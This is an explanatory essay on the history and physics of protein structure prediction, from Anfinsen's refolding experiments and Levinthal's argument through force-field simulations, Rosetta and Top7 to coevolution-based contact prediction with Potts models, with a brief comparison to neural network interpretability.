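# Protein structure prediction without a theory of folding, and what it implies for understanding neural networks

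## What the protein folding problem asks

The protein folding problem concerns how a chain of amino acids folds into the three-dimensional shape in which it works in a living cell. Biochemists have studied it since about 1960, both to understand the physics and because calculating the shape would save a great deal of laboratory measurement. In 2020 AlphaFold, a computer system from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, predicted protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments do. Its predictions came without an explanation of how proteins fold, and how much that matters is still disputed.

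### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and each unit in the chain is called a residue. Living things build their proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, and it comes directly from the DNA of a gene. Proteins catalyze chemical reactions, transport molecules and carry out the chemistry of vision (Chan and Dill, 1993, *The Protein Folding Problem*). They also make up skin, hair and tendon.

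An unfolded protein chain is a loose coil that changes shape constantly as water molecules hit it. Under normal conditions, most chains fold into a compact native state, which is one shape or a set of very similar shapes in which each residue has a definite place relative to the others. What the protein can do depends on this shape. Folding brings together residues that are far apart along the chain, and these can form, for example, a pocket that holds one kind of molecule and speeds up one reaction. Soft Machines' blog essay *AI and the problems of protein folding* uses a boiled egg to illustrate the loss of a native state. Heat partly unfolds ovalbumin, the main protein in egg white, and on cooling the chains link into a soft solid instead of returning to their old shape, even though their sequence has not changed.

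Drug designers care about shapes too, since a chemist who knows the shape of a viral protein can look for a molecule that blocks it. Measuring a protein's shape is much slower than reading its sequence, and the usual method, X-ray crystallography, requires a crystal of the protein, which may not form. Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, put the gap at about 1,000 known sequences for every known structure. The early structures didn't suggest an easy shortcut either. When John Kendrew and his co-workers published the shape of myoglobin in 1958, the first for any globular protein, they remarked on its lack of symmetry and its complexity, which was greater than any theory had led them to expect.

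### Anfinsen's refolding experiments

It was not obvious that a protein's sequence alone could determine its shape, since cells could have had machinery that moulds each chain. Christian Anfinsen, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health, tested this with ribonuclease, a cattle enzyme of 124 residues that cuts up RNA. Four bridges between sulfur atoms, called disulfide bonds, tie its chain together. Anfinsen's group put the enzyme into concentrated urea, which loosens the fold, and mercaptoethanol, which breaks the bridges. This left a limp chain with no activity. Anfinsen and Haber (1961), in *Studies on the Reduction and Re-formation of Protein Disulfide Bonds*, then left the unfolded chains in a neutral buffer exposed to air, with nothing else from the cell present, and most of the activity came back.

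Eight sulfur atoms can pair off in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, of which only one is native. Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (1973), describes an experiment in which his group let the bridges re-form while the chains were still in urea. The sulfur atoms paired more or less at random, and the "scrambled" enzyme had about 1 percent of normal activity, roughly what one correct pairing in 105 would give. The group then removed the urea and added a little mercaptoethanol, so that bridges could break and form again. The mixture gradually turned into a uniform product that they could not tell from the native enzyme. The chain itself was the only thing in the flask that held information about the right shape. Anfinsen concluded that the whole process was driven by free energy, the quantity (energy, less an allowance for disorder) that physical systems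 at a fixed temperature and pressure tend to minimise.

According to Anfinsen's thermodynamic hypothesis, a protein's native state in its normal surroundings is the one in which the free energy of the whole system, including water and salts, is lowest. The sequence therefore determines the structure in a given environment, but textbook summaries tend to leave out the environment.

Anfinsen reported exceptions himself. His group had found an enzyme in cells that speeds up the reshuffling of disulfide bonds, and it scrambled the bonds in insulin and chymotrypsin. Cells make both proteins as longer chains, which lose internal stretches after the bonds have formed, and what remains is no longer enough to specify the fold. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, point to proteins that crystallise in several structures, and to proteins involved in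 the fusion of viruses with cell membranes, which are not always in their lowest-energy state. According to Soft Machines, around 30 percent of the proteins in human cells have no single shape, and another 20 percent contain substantial disordered stretches. Some chains also need other proteins, called chaperones, to avoid getting stuck half-folded. The hypothesis still holds well enough for a large class of compact proteins, so it makes sense to try to work out their structures from their sequences.

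### Levinthal's argument

If a chain ends up in its lowest free-energy shape, one might imagine that it tries out shapes until it hits the best one. Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, pointed out in the late 1960s that there is nowhere near enough time. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give the standard version. Take a chain of about 100 residues and suppose that each link between neighbours has just three possible positions. The number of shapes is

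3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Let the chain try 10¹³ shapes a second, or about 3 × 10²⁰ a year. Trying them all then takes

(5 × 10⁴⁷) ÷ (3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 10²⁷ years,

which is some 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. Real proteins of this size often fold in a second or less.

The figures for a blind search depend on the assumptions, and published versions differ widely, but no reasonable assumptions make such a search feasible. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, used 10⁷⁰ shapes for a 100-residue chain and got 10⁵² years. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, the notes of a talk, gave 10³⁰⁰ configurations for 150 residues, of which a chain could sample at most about 10⁸ before reaching its final state.

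Levinthal took this to mean that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest. He did not present it as a paradox. He also doubted that the final state had to be the lowest in free energy, since a protein could settle in any energy well deep enough to withstand ordinary disturbances. His evidence came from alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that refolds fastest at 37 °C but stays folded up to 90 °C. A mutant form refolds only below 37 °C but is just as stable once folded. So a protein can be stable under conditions in which it cannot fold, which is odd if only stability matters. But the slow step turned out to be the joining of two chains, so the experiment is better evidence about how multi-chain proteins assemble than about how one chain folds.

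How much steering does a chain need? Very little, according to a model that Zwanzig and colleagues solved exactly. Each of N links is either correct or incorrect and flips between the two independently of its neighbours, and an incorrect link costs an energy U. The average time to reach the fully correct chain is approximately

T ≈ (1 + K)ᴺ ÷ (N k₀), where K = ν e^(−U/kT).

Here ν is the number of incorrect positions open to each link (two, in this case), k₀ is the rate at which correct links go wrong, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. With no penalty, K equals 2 and (1 + K)ᴺ equals 3¹⁰⁰, as in the blind search. With a penalty of 2kT, K drops to 0.27 and (1 + K)ᴺ falls to about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. At the flipping rates they assumed (a billion a second for an incorrect link), the chain folds in about a second.

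The model builds in the answer by assuming that every link already prefers its native position. It shows that a modest bias is enough, but doesn't explain how a real sequence produces one. Theorists picture the bias as a funnel-shaped energy landscape.

### Three questions under one name

Dill and MacCallum divide the protein folding problem into three questions: which forces determine the fold, how a chain folds so fast, and how to compute the native state from the sequence.

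The forces make up what Dill and MacCallum call the folding code. Hydrophobic (water-avoiding) residues tend to gather in the protein's core and water-loving ones on its surface. Hydrogen bonds hold together helices and sheets, the regular elements of most folds. Atoms pack tightly, and charged residues attract or repel one another. Entropy opposes folding, because a loose chain can take vastly more shapes than a compact one. They think the pattern of hydrophobic and water-loving residues largely determines the fold, but the early hope of predicting structures from simple patterns in the sequence was not fulfilled.

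How fast a protein folds depends on its folding mechanism, which includes the folding pathway, the order in which parts of the chain take shape. Dill and MacCallum define a mechanism as a narrative that explains how the course of folding follows from the sequence and the solution conditions. It should apply to a broad range of proteins and predict differences in their routes and rates, so a record of how one protein folded, in a test tube or a simulation, is not enough. In 2012 they judged that biology still had no such account.

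Structure prediction means computing a protein's native state by any method that works. In 1997, Karplus noted that a complete solution of the folding process would also provide structure prediction. He thought it more likely, however, that prediction would come separately, from analyzing known structures rather than simulating folding on a computer, and this is more or less what happened.

AlphaFold answers the question of structure prediction, at least for most single proteins that have a definite fold. It does not directly address the folding code or the folding mechanism. Bouatta and colleagues liken solving the prediction task to acquiring a powerful new experimental technique, which supplies structures but does not automatically advance understanding of folding. *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* likewise distinguishes prediction, which may be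 solved, from the question of how a protein reaches its native state, which is not. Because AlphaFold is right about so many sequences, it might have learned something about the forces involved, and might even have learned something about the pathway. Or it might have learned only regularities in the structures people had already measured, in which case understanding of the folding code and the mechanism has advanced little.

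### How researchers check a prediction

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures, and structure predictors learn from it. It held about 1,600 structures in 1994, more than 80,000 in 2012 and, according to Bouatta and colleagues, about 175,000 in 2021. Many of these resemble one another, and Dill and MacCallum counted only about 4,000 structural families and 1,200 folds among the 80,000. Because most of the archive consists of crystal structures, Bouatta and colleagues suggest regarding AlphaFold as predicting the structure a protein has under conditions in which it is likely to crystallise, which is not necessarily its lowest free-energy state in the body.

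Because the PDB is public, anyone designing a prediction method can look up the answers, which makes honest testing difficult. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, avoids this problem. John Moult and colleagues started it in 1994, and it has run every two years since. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. They send out the sequences, typically more than 100, and research groups have three weeks to return predictions. The experimental structures become public only afterwards, and assessors compare them with the predictions. Some targets have relatives of known structure in the PDB that a method can use as templates. Free-modelling targets have no detectable relative there, which makes them the hardest.

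To compare a prediction with an experimental structure, the assessors lay one over the other and measure the distances between corresponding residues in ångström (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring residues sit about 3.8 Å apart. One badly placed tail can ruin the average error of an otherwise excellent model, so the main CASP measure, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), instead averages the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. A model with 60 percent of its residues within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 82.5 out of 100. As a rule of thumb, Bouatta and colleagues take 70 to mean that the overall layout is right and 90 that the atomic detail is right too. Above 95, the prediction is within the accuracy of the experiments.

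TM-score runs from 0 to 1 and gives each residue credit according to how closely it matches. An exact match gets full credit, a residue off by a set reference distance gets half, and one farther off gets less. The reference distance is about 3.7 Å for a chain of 100 residues and grows with chain length, so that a given score means much the same for short and long proteins. Researchers usually take a score above 0.5 to mean that two structures have the same overall fold.

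Both measures compare finished shapes, so even scores of 100 on every CASP target would contain no information about the order in which the parts of any chain folded.

### Neural networks

AlphaFold is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Programmers leave the choice of weights to an automatic procedure called training. It starts from more or less random values and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. AlphaFold's examples were protein sequences with known structures. Someone can inspect every weight in a trained network and still have little idea why it gives the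 outputs it does. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer the network's computation into something people can follow. Some of what its researchers want, such as knowing in advance how a network will behave, might be available without reverse-engineering it, from a second model that predicts its behavior well, much as biologists now get structures without a theory of folding.

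## Predicting structure from physics

If Anfinsen's thermodynamic hypothesis holds, a good enough calculation of free energy should give a protein's native state without using any other protein's structure. The calculation needs an energy function, which assigns an energy to each possible shape of the chain, and a search that finds the shapes with the lowest free energy among the enormous number that Levinthal estimated. The prediction fails if the search never comes near the native state or if the energy function has its minimum in the wrong place.

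### The force field

Quantum mechanics determines the energy of a molecule, but solving its equations again and again for a whole protein and the water around it costs far too much. Most researchers use a force field instead, which treats atoms as small charged balls joined by springs. A typical one looks like this:

E = Σ K(b − b₀)² + Σ H(θ − θ₀)² + Σ V[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶] + Σ Cqq′/r

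The first sum runs over the chemical bonds, each with a preferred length b₀ and a stiffness K. Stretching a typical carbon–hydrogen bond by a tenth of an ångström takes about 3.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), nearly six times the typical energy of thermal motion, so bonds stay close to their preferred lengths. The second sum has the same form for the angles θ between neighbouring bonds, with stiffness H.

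The third sum covers torsions, or twists about a bond. The energy rises and falls n times as the twist angle φ goes through a full circle. V sets the height of the peaks, and δ sets their positions. Twisting takes much less energy than stretching or bending, so a chain folds mainly by turning about its bonds.

The last two sums run over pairs of atoms, a distance r apart, that are not linked by a short run of bonds. The van der Waals term rises steeply when two atoms overlap. At slightly longer range it gives a weak attraction, with its lowest energy, −ε, at about 1.12σ. The electrostatic term makes charges q and q′ attract or repel each other, and C is a constant. Hydrogen bonds come mostly from this term. Water-avoiding residues tend to cluster because of the behaviour of thousands of simulated water molecules, which follow the same formula as the protein, and not because of a separate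 term.

Every type of atom, bond and twist needs its own numbers, which developers fit to quantum calculations on small molecules and to laboratory measurements. AMBER and CHARMM, two widely used families of force fields, share this general form and differ mostly in the numbers.

### Running a simulation

Molecular dynamics uses the energy function to simulate how the chain moves. The program places the chain in a box of water and gives every atom a random velocity that suits the temperature. It computes the force on each atom from the slope of the energy, divides by the atom's mass to get an acceleration, and moves all the atoms a tiny step forward in time. Then it computes the forces at the new positions and repeats the process.

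The step has to be much shorter than the fastest vibration in the system, or the simulation blows up. Bonds to hydrogen vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Programs usually hold those bonds rigid and take steps of 2 femtoseconds. One millisecond of simulated time then needs

10⁻³ ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

A small protein and the water around it might contain 20,000 atoms, which form 200 million pairs, although programs avoid most of the work by approximating the forces between distant atoms. If each step covered two femtoseconds and took a thousandth of a second to compute, simulating one millisecond would take about 16 years.

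If the simulation runs long enough, the share of time the chain spends in each shape reflects that shape's free energy. The simulation also records every intermediate shape on the way to the final structure, so in principle the same calculation could address the folding pathway as well as the native state.

### Minimal frustration and the funnel

A random sequence of amino acids usually has no single shape with much lower energy than all the others. Bringing together one pair of residues that attract each other may force another such pair apart, a conflict physicists call frustration. The same kind of conflict occurs in spin glasses, magnetic materials in which some pairs of neighbouring atoms have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite ways. Spin glasses have many arrangements of nearly equal energy and get stuck in one or another.

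Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987), in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, proposed that natural proteins largely escape this. In the native state, the preferences of nearby residues along the chain agree with the contacts between distant ones. They called this the principle of minimal frustration and credited the biophysicist Nobuhiro Gō with using the idea in his earlier models.

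Their own model gives each residue one native state and ν others, with ν around 10. Native interactions all have favourable energies. For the rest they drew energies at random, on the assumption that changing one residue's state swings distant parts of the chain into quite different surroundings. If none of the residues is native, their formula for the temperature at which the chain freezes reduces to

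T₀ = Δ ÷ √(2 ln ν).

Here Δ² is the variance in energy that each residue contributes, and temperature is in units of energy. With ν = 10, T₀ is about 0.47Δ. Below T₀, a chain gets stuck in one of its low-energy shapes, and identical chains get stuck in different ones. This freezing temperature is higher when the energies of wrong contacts vary more. A protein therefore folds reliably only if its native contacts are favorable enough, compared with wrong ones, to make the native state stable above T₀.

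The funnel illustrates the same idea, with its width standing for the number of available shapes and its depth for their energy. Shapes with more native contacts are fewer and have lower energy, so the funnel narrows towards the bottom. A chain can start anywhere on the rim and drift down without following a particular route. Wolynes argues in his 2014 review, *Evolution, Energy Landscapes and the Paradoxes of Protein Folding*, that evolution produced this funnel, since a sequence whose landscape was too rough would not have folded reliably enough to be useful.

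The theory explains why a search can finish in a fraction of a second, why small proteins tend to be either folded or unfolded with little in between, and why some chains get trapped. It doesn't predict a protein's structure from its sequence. Bryngelson and Wolynes label each residue's correct state "0", and their model can't determine which state that is.

Gō models have the same limitation. A researcher starts from the known native structure, lists its contacts and assigns favourable energy only to those, which removes frustration. According to *The Energy Landscapes of Repeat-Containing Proteins*, such models often correctly predict whether a protein has folding intermediates and what its transition state looks like. The transition state is the set of partly folded shapes from which a chain is as likely to unfold again as to finish folding. Much of the folding mechanism therefore seems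 to follow from the geometry of the finished structure. But a Gō model needs that structure as input, and it is unreliable wherever contacts absent from the native structure affect folding.

### Contact order

The simplest evidence that geometry matters came from measured folding rates. Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates of Single Domain Proteins*, compared 12 small, unrelated proteins using a quantity called relative contact order:

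CO = Σ ΔS ÷ (L × N).

L is the length of the chain in residues, N is the number of contacts in the native state, and ΔS is the distance along the chain between the two residues in a contact. If contacting residues in a 100-residue protein are on average 10 places apart, its contact order is 0.10. Helices have low contact order because their contacts join residues three or four places apart, whereas sheets often join distant parts of the chain.

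Proteins with low contact order folded faster. The correlation between contact order and the logarithm of the folding rate had a magnitude of 0.81, so contact order accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. Length and stability correlated much more weakly, at 0.20 and 0.13, which could easily have been chance. Theorists had disagreed about the direction of the effect, because some expected local contacts to slow folding by stabilising the unfolded chain or roughening the energy landscape. Low contact order probably speeds folding because bringing distant residues together takes away much of the chain's freedom before many contacts have formed to compensate.

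Twelve proteins is a small sample, and the authors called their results preliminary. The rule failed when others extended it. *Folding of a LysM Domain* describes a 48-residue domain that folds much faster than its contact order suggests, and reports that relative contact order fails for short peptides and for large proteins that fold in several stages. Leaving out the division by length improves the predictions. With or without that division, the formula needs the native structure as input, so it can estimate how fast a protein of known shape will fold but can't predict the shape.

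### Simulations that reached the native state

Landscape theory left open whether a force field, given only a sequence, would produce a funnel with its bottom at the native structure. For a long time computers were too slow to test this. The villin headpiece, a 36-residue fragment that became a standard test, takes 10 to 100 microseconds to fold. *Electronic polarization stabilizes tertiary structure prediction of HP-36* describes an early landmark simulation by Duan and Kollman that covered one microsecond.

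Folding@home, a project that runs simulations on volunteers' computers, replaced one long run with many short ones. This works because a small protein spends most of its folding time waiting for a chance fluctuation to carry it over an energy barrier, and the crossing itself is quick. If the average wait is 10 microseconds, about 1 run in 500 should fold within 20 nanoseconds, so 10,000 such runs should give about 20 folding events. Snow, Nguyen and colleagues (2002) ran tens of thousands of trajectories of 5 to 20 nanoseconds, 700 microseconds in all, on variants of a designed mini-protein called BBA5. The simulated folding dynamics agreed well with measurements of how the protein responds to sudden heating by a laser. But short runs can miss slow folding routes, and the estimate depends on the barrier crossing being much shorter than each run.

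D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, built the Anton supercomputer for long simulations, using chips designed specifically for molecular dynamics. In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, Shaw and colleagues (2010) used it to simulate FiP35, a tiny protein domain made of three strands. Another group had simulated FiP35 for 10 microseconds, which took more than three months on a supercomputer, but the chain never reached its native state. Later work attributed the failure to the force field. Shaw's group used a modified version of the AMBER force field, and FiP35 folded from a fully stretched chain to within about 1 Å of the crystal structure. In two runs of 100 microseconds each, it folded eight times and unfolded seven. The average folding time was 10 microseconds, compared with 14 in experiments, and the parts formed in the same order each time.

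The force field got the structure almost exactly right, but the simulated protein melted at a temperature about 40 °C higher than the real one, which is a large error.

A year later, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) tested the approach more broadly in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*. They simulated 12 domains of 10 to 80 residues, including helical, sheet and mixed structures, in explicit water with a single modified CHARMM force field. Eleven folded to their native structures. The twelfth, the three-helix Engrailed homeodomain, was unstable in simulation, so they replaced it with a different homeodomain, which did fold. They then ran each protein near its melting temperature, where it folds and unfolds repeatedly, and collected a total of about 8 milliseconds of simulation and more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the typical folded shape was within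 2 Å of the experimental structure.

In these runs, the overall layout of the chain and some of its helices and strands appeared before most of the contacts between distant residues. Structures that already appeared intermittently in the unfolded chain tended to form first. For 9 of the 11 proteins the group analysed, the different pathways shared more than 60 percent of their native contacts at any given stage, and the group considered them variations on one route. The other two proteins each had two distinct routes. These findings come close to the general account of folding that Dill and MacCallum found missing in 2012, at least for small proteins that fold very quickly.

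The choice of proteins matters, though, because fast folders have low free-energy barriers and none of the 12 contained disulfide bonds or other chemical groups that complicate folding. Klaus Schulten, a University of Illinois biophysicist who also ran large simulations, called Anton a major advance but told C&EN (*Anton Supercomputer Proves Its Mettle*, 2012) that only about 10 percent of protein-folding problems could be done this way. Lane, Shukla and colleagues (2013), who worked on Folding@home, reported that the folding times simulations could reach had grown exponentially over a decade. They argued that their own method, distributed computing, could handle larger and slower proteins than Anton.

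### Rosetta's fragments

David Baker's group at the University of Washington developed Rosetta, a program that searched with less computation because it did not simulate motion. The group assumed that a short stretch of chain takes roughly the same range of shapes as similar stretches in proteins of known structure. For each stretch of three or nine residues, Rosetta collected fragments from the PDB, and it built whole chains by swapping fragments in at random.

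The program used a Monte Carlo search, scoring the new shape after each swap. It kept changes that improved the score and sometimes kept changes that worsened it, to escape dead ends. The score rewarded compact shapes with paired strands and hydrophobic residues in the core. Much of the score came from statistics on known structures, such as how crowded the surroundings of each kind of residue usually are. Rosetta therefore combined physics with pattern-matching, even though it had no template for the whole protein.

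Simons, Strauss and Baker (2001), in *Prospects for ab initio Protein Structural Genomics*, ran Rosetta 1,000 times on each of 172 proteins, most of them under 100 residues, after removing the proteins' relatives from the fragment library. They clustered similar results and compared the centres of the largest clusters with the true structures. They counted a model as a hit if its root mean square deviation, a kind of average distance between matching atoms, was under 7 Å, a loose standard that is nearly twice the spacing between neighbouring residues.

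| Proteins | Number tested | At least one of 1,000 models within 7 Å | One of the top five clusters within 7 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 residues | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 50–100 residues, mainly helices | 46 | 43 | 20 |
| 50–100 residues, mainly sheets | 27 | 11 | 5 |
| 50–100 residues, mixed | 54 | 39 | 21 |
| Over 100 residues | 15 | 7 | 2 |

Rosetta found a roughly correct shape for 130 of the 172 proteins, but only 73 had one among the top five clusters. The program often generated a good shape without selecting it. For most proteins, the energy function also ranked some wrong shapes above the native structure. For sheet proteins of more than 80 residues, the native structure still scored best, but the search failed to find any shape that scored as well. Sheets are harder to assemble from local pieces because their strands may be far apart along the chain.

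Even a poor model could hint at a protein's function if it resembled a known structure closely enough. But the typical model was far less accurate than a chemist would need to design a drug.

### Top7

Two years later the same group used Rosetta to design a new protein rather than predict the structure of an existing one. Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues (2003) sketched an arrangement of helices and strands that did not occur in the PDB, as described in *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy*. Rosetta assembled fragments into 172 backbones that matched the sketch, and a companion program searched for a sequence to fit each one. This stage used a more detailed energy function than the 2001 test, with van der Waals forces, hydrogen bonds and an approximate treatment of water.

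None of the first sequences fitted well. The backbones left no room for tightly packed cores, so the group alternated between improving the sequence for a fixed backbone and adjusting the backbone for a fixed sequence. After 15 rounds the backbone of the best design had shifted by only 1.1 Å, but just 31 percent of its residues were unchanged. Earlier designs, from a version of the method that tolerated more overlap between atoms, were stable but somewhat loose inside.

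The group made the resulting 93-residue protein, Top7, in bacteria and determined its structure by X-ray crystallography. The backbone matched the design to 1.17 Å. The protein gave nearly the same optical signal at 98 °C as at 25 °C, and unfolding it took 13.2 kcal/mol, more than for most natural proteins of its size. Yet the best blind predictions at CASP for natural proteins of 90 to 100 residues were more than 4 Å off.

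The group could build a structure this accurately, even though it could not predict one, because design allows the sequence to change. A predictor has to accept the sequence it is given, but a designer can keep changing it until one shape beats the alternatives by a margin wide enough to leave room for errors in the energy function. Kuhlman and colleagues also pointed out that natural proteins have functions, which can leave parts of them in less than ideal shapes, whereas Top7 had none. They did not have to plan the order in which Top7 would fold or design specifically against competing shapes.

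Top7 is good evidence that the energy function captured much of what makes a protein stable. It is weaker evidence about folding in general, because it is a single successful design and its designers were free to choose an easy case. Researchers with a partial understanding could build a new protein while they still could not predict the structures of ordinary ones.

### Why simulation did not become a general predictor

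The first obstacle is that a protein's stability is a small difference between large numbers. Bryngelson and Wolynes cite an experimental estimate that each residue loses about 5.1 calories per mole per kelvin of entropy when the chain folds. At 25 °C this is about 1.5 kcal/mol per residue, or 150 kcal/mol for a chain of 100. Contacts within the protein and the effects of water must more than offset this loss, and even for the unusually stable Top7 the surplus is only 13 kcal/mol. An error of 0.1 kcal/mol per residue, always in the same direction, adds up to 10 kcal/mol over 100 residues and can make a wrong shape appear the most stable.

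According to *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data*, a force field that makes helices too stable may fold a helical protein correctly because of that error. The paper therefore recommends testing each force field on at least one helical protein and one sheet protein.

The search also becomes harder as proteins grow. A protein that takes a second to fold needs 5 × 10¹⁴ steps of simulation, a thousand times as many as one that takes a millisecond. Larger proteins also have more atoms and more ways to get stuck. Bryngelson and Wolynes had warned that if a prediction program weights its rules badly, its scoring function will resemble the energy of a spin glass, and a step-by-step search will become extremely slow. An inaccurate energy function can therefore make the search harder too.

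Outside information can help with both problems. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science for ab initio protein structure prediction* describes how Ken Dill and colleagues gave their simulations partly reliable predictions of which residues touch. With these predictions, the simulations found accurate native structures for some small proteins in CASP.

Hardware has improved greatly since 2011, and D. E. Shaw Research has built two more generations of Anton. But an ordinary graphics processor still simulates only about a microsecond a day for a small protein in water, so a millisecond takes nearly three years. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly start simulations from a structure they already have, from an experiment or a program such as AlphaFold, and use them to study how the protein moves or how tightly a drug binds. Simulations have also become training data.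 Microsoft researchers trained BioEmu, a neural network published in 2025, partly on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, 25 times the total in the 2011 Anton study. BioEmu samples the shapes a protein can adopt with a small fraction of the computation needed to simulate them.

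## Reading contacts from related sequences

A list of the residue pairs that touch in a protein's native state rules out nearly every wrong shape at the start, so the search and the energy function that held back physics-based prediction matter much less. Biologists had long suspected that they could get such a list by comparing the sequences of related proteins, even if nobody had measured a structure for any of them. The idea began to work well around 2010, and DeepMind built the first version of AlphaFold on it.

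### Lining up the relatives

Proteins with a common ancestor usually have nearly the same fold, although many of their residues differ. A program searches sequence databases for a protein's relatives and arranges them in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), in which each row is one protein and each column holds residues that descend from the same position in the ancestor. Some lineages have gained or lost residues, so the program adds gaps to keep the columns aligned, though it can make mistakes. *Predicting and designing proteins (2)*, by the blogger Quinn, describes an alignment as both a historical hypothesis and a table of data.

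Residues that touch tend to change together. Suppose a mutation replaces a large residue in a protein's core with a small one, leaving a cavity. The protein usually survives but becomes less stable, and a later mutation that puts a larger residue beside the cavity can restore the stability. Natural selection favours descendants with both changes. Over millions of years, the two alignment columns vary together, a pattern biologists call coevolution.

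The same thing can happen with electric charge. In this invented alignment, K is lysine, which is positively charged, and E is glutamate, which is negatively charged. G, L and V are uncharged.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein a | K | E | G | L |
| Protein b | K | E | G | V |
| Protein c | E | K | G | L |
| Protein d | E | K | G | V |

Mutual information measures how much one column reveals about another:

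MI = Σ f(A,B) log₂[f(A,B) ÷ (f(A) f(B))].

Here f(A) is the fraction of proteins with amino acid A in the first column, f(B) is the fraction with B in the second, and f(A,B) is the fraction with both. The sum runs over all combinations that occur. In columns 1 and 2, K–E and E–K each occur in half the proteins. If the columns were independent, each pair would occur in a quarter. Each pair therefore contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the columns share 1 bit of information.

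Column 3 shares no information with any other column because it is always glycine, though that glycine may be vital to the protein. Column 4 varies, but L and V each occur as often with K as with E in column 1, so those two columns share no information either.

Four proteins are too few to rule out chance. If column 2 held its two Ks and two Es in random order, it would share a full bit with column 1 one time in three. Real alignments need hundreds or thousands of sequences, and those sequences have to differ, because a hundred near-copies from closely related bacteria add little information beyond the first. To correct for this, Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, divided each sequence's weight by the number of sequences in the alignment more than 80 percent identical to it, including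 itself. The effective number of sequences, which is the sum of these weights, was typically a third to a half of the total.

### Correlation without contact

Even with thousands of sequences, mutual information is a poor guide to contacts. Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, put much of the blame on chains of correlation. Suppose residue A touches B and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. Let each position hold one of two equally common amino acids, and let touching residues have matching types in 90 percent of the relatives. A and C then match whenever both links hold or both fail, which happens in

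0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

of the relatives. That gives them 0.32 bits of mutual information, although they never meet. Two residues elsewhere in the protein that do touch, but match only 80 percent of the time, share 0.28 bits. Anyone who ranks pairs by mutual information will put the false contact above the real one.

Direct coupling analysis, which Martin Weigt and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses all the columns at once to find a set of direct links that would together produce all the observed correlations. In the example, the links A–B and B–C are enough. If a match counts as +1 and a mismatch as −1, the average is 0.8 for A–B, 0.8 for B–C and 0.64 for A–C. Put these correlations in a 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal, and the inverse of that matrix has −2.22 for both A–B and B–C but exactly zero for A–C, so the false contact disappears. With real data, the entries for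 false contacts are only approximately zero.

### The Potts model

Direct coupling analysis uses a model from the physics of magnets, related to the spin glasses that Bryngelson and Wolynes compared with proteins. In a Potts model, each atom of a material is in one of several states, and some combinations of states have lower energy than others. For a protein family, each alignment column takes the place of an atom. It has 21 states, the 20 amino acids and a gap. The model gives every possible sequence a probability:

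P(sequence) = (1/Z) exp[Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) + Σ eᵢⱼ(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)].

Aᵢ is the amino acid in column i. The first sum runs over columns, and hᵢ(A) reflects how well amino acid A suits position i regardless of the amino acids at other positions. The second sum runs over pairs of columns. The coupling eᵢⱼ(A,B) is positive if A at position i and B at position j occur together more often than expected from the rest of the model, and negative if less often. In the invented alignment, K–E and E–K would get positive couplings, and K–K and E–E negative ones. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

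Many models could reproduce how often each amino acid and each pair of amino acids occurs in an alignment. Of these, the Potts model is the most even distribution, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those frequencies.

Physicists usually start from the couplings and work out how a material behaves. Here the researchers had the behaviour, in the form of thousands of sequences, and needed the couplings. An exact fit is hopeless, because Z is a sum over every possible sequence, which for 100 residues means 21¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³²) terms. Weigt's first algorithm approximated the answer but took about two days on a desktop computer for 70 columns. Morcos and colleagues assumed that the couplings are weak, which reduces the fit to a single step. For each pair of columns and each pair of amino acids, they calculated

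Cᵢⱼ(A,B) = fᵢⱼ(A,B) − fᵢ(A) fⱼ(B),

which is the difference between the observed frequency and the one expected from independent columns. They put all these numbers into one large matrix, inverted it and reversed the signs to get the couplings, much as in the three-residue example. This was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster.

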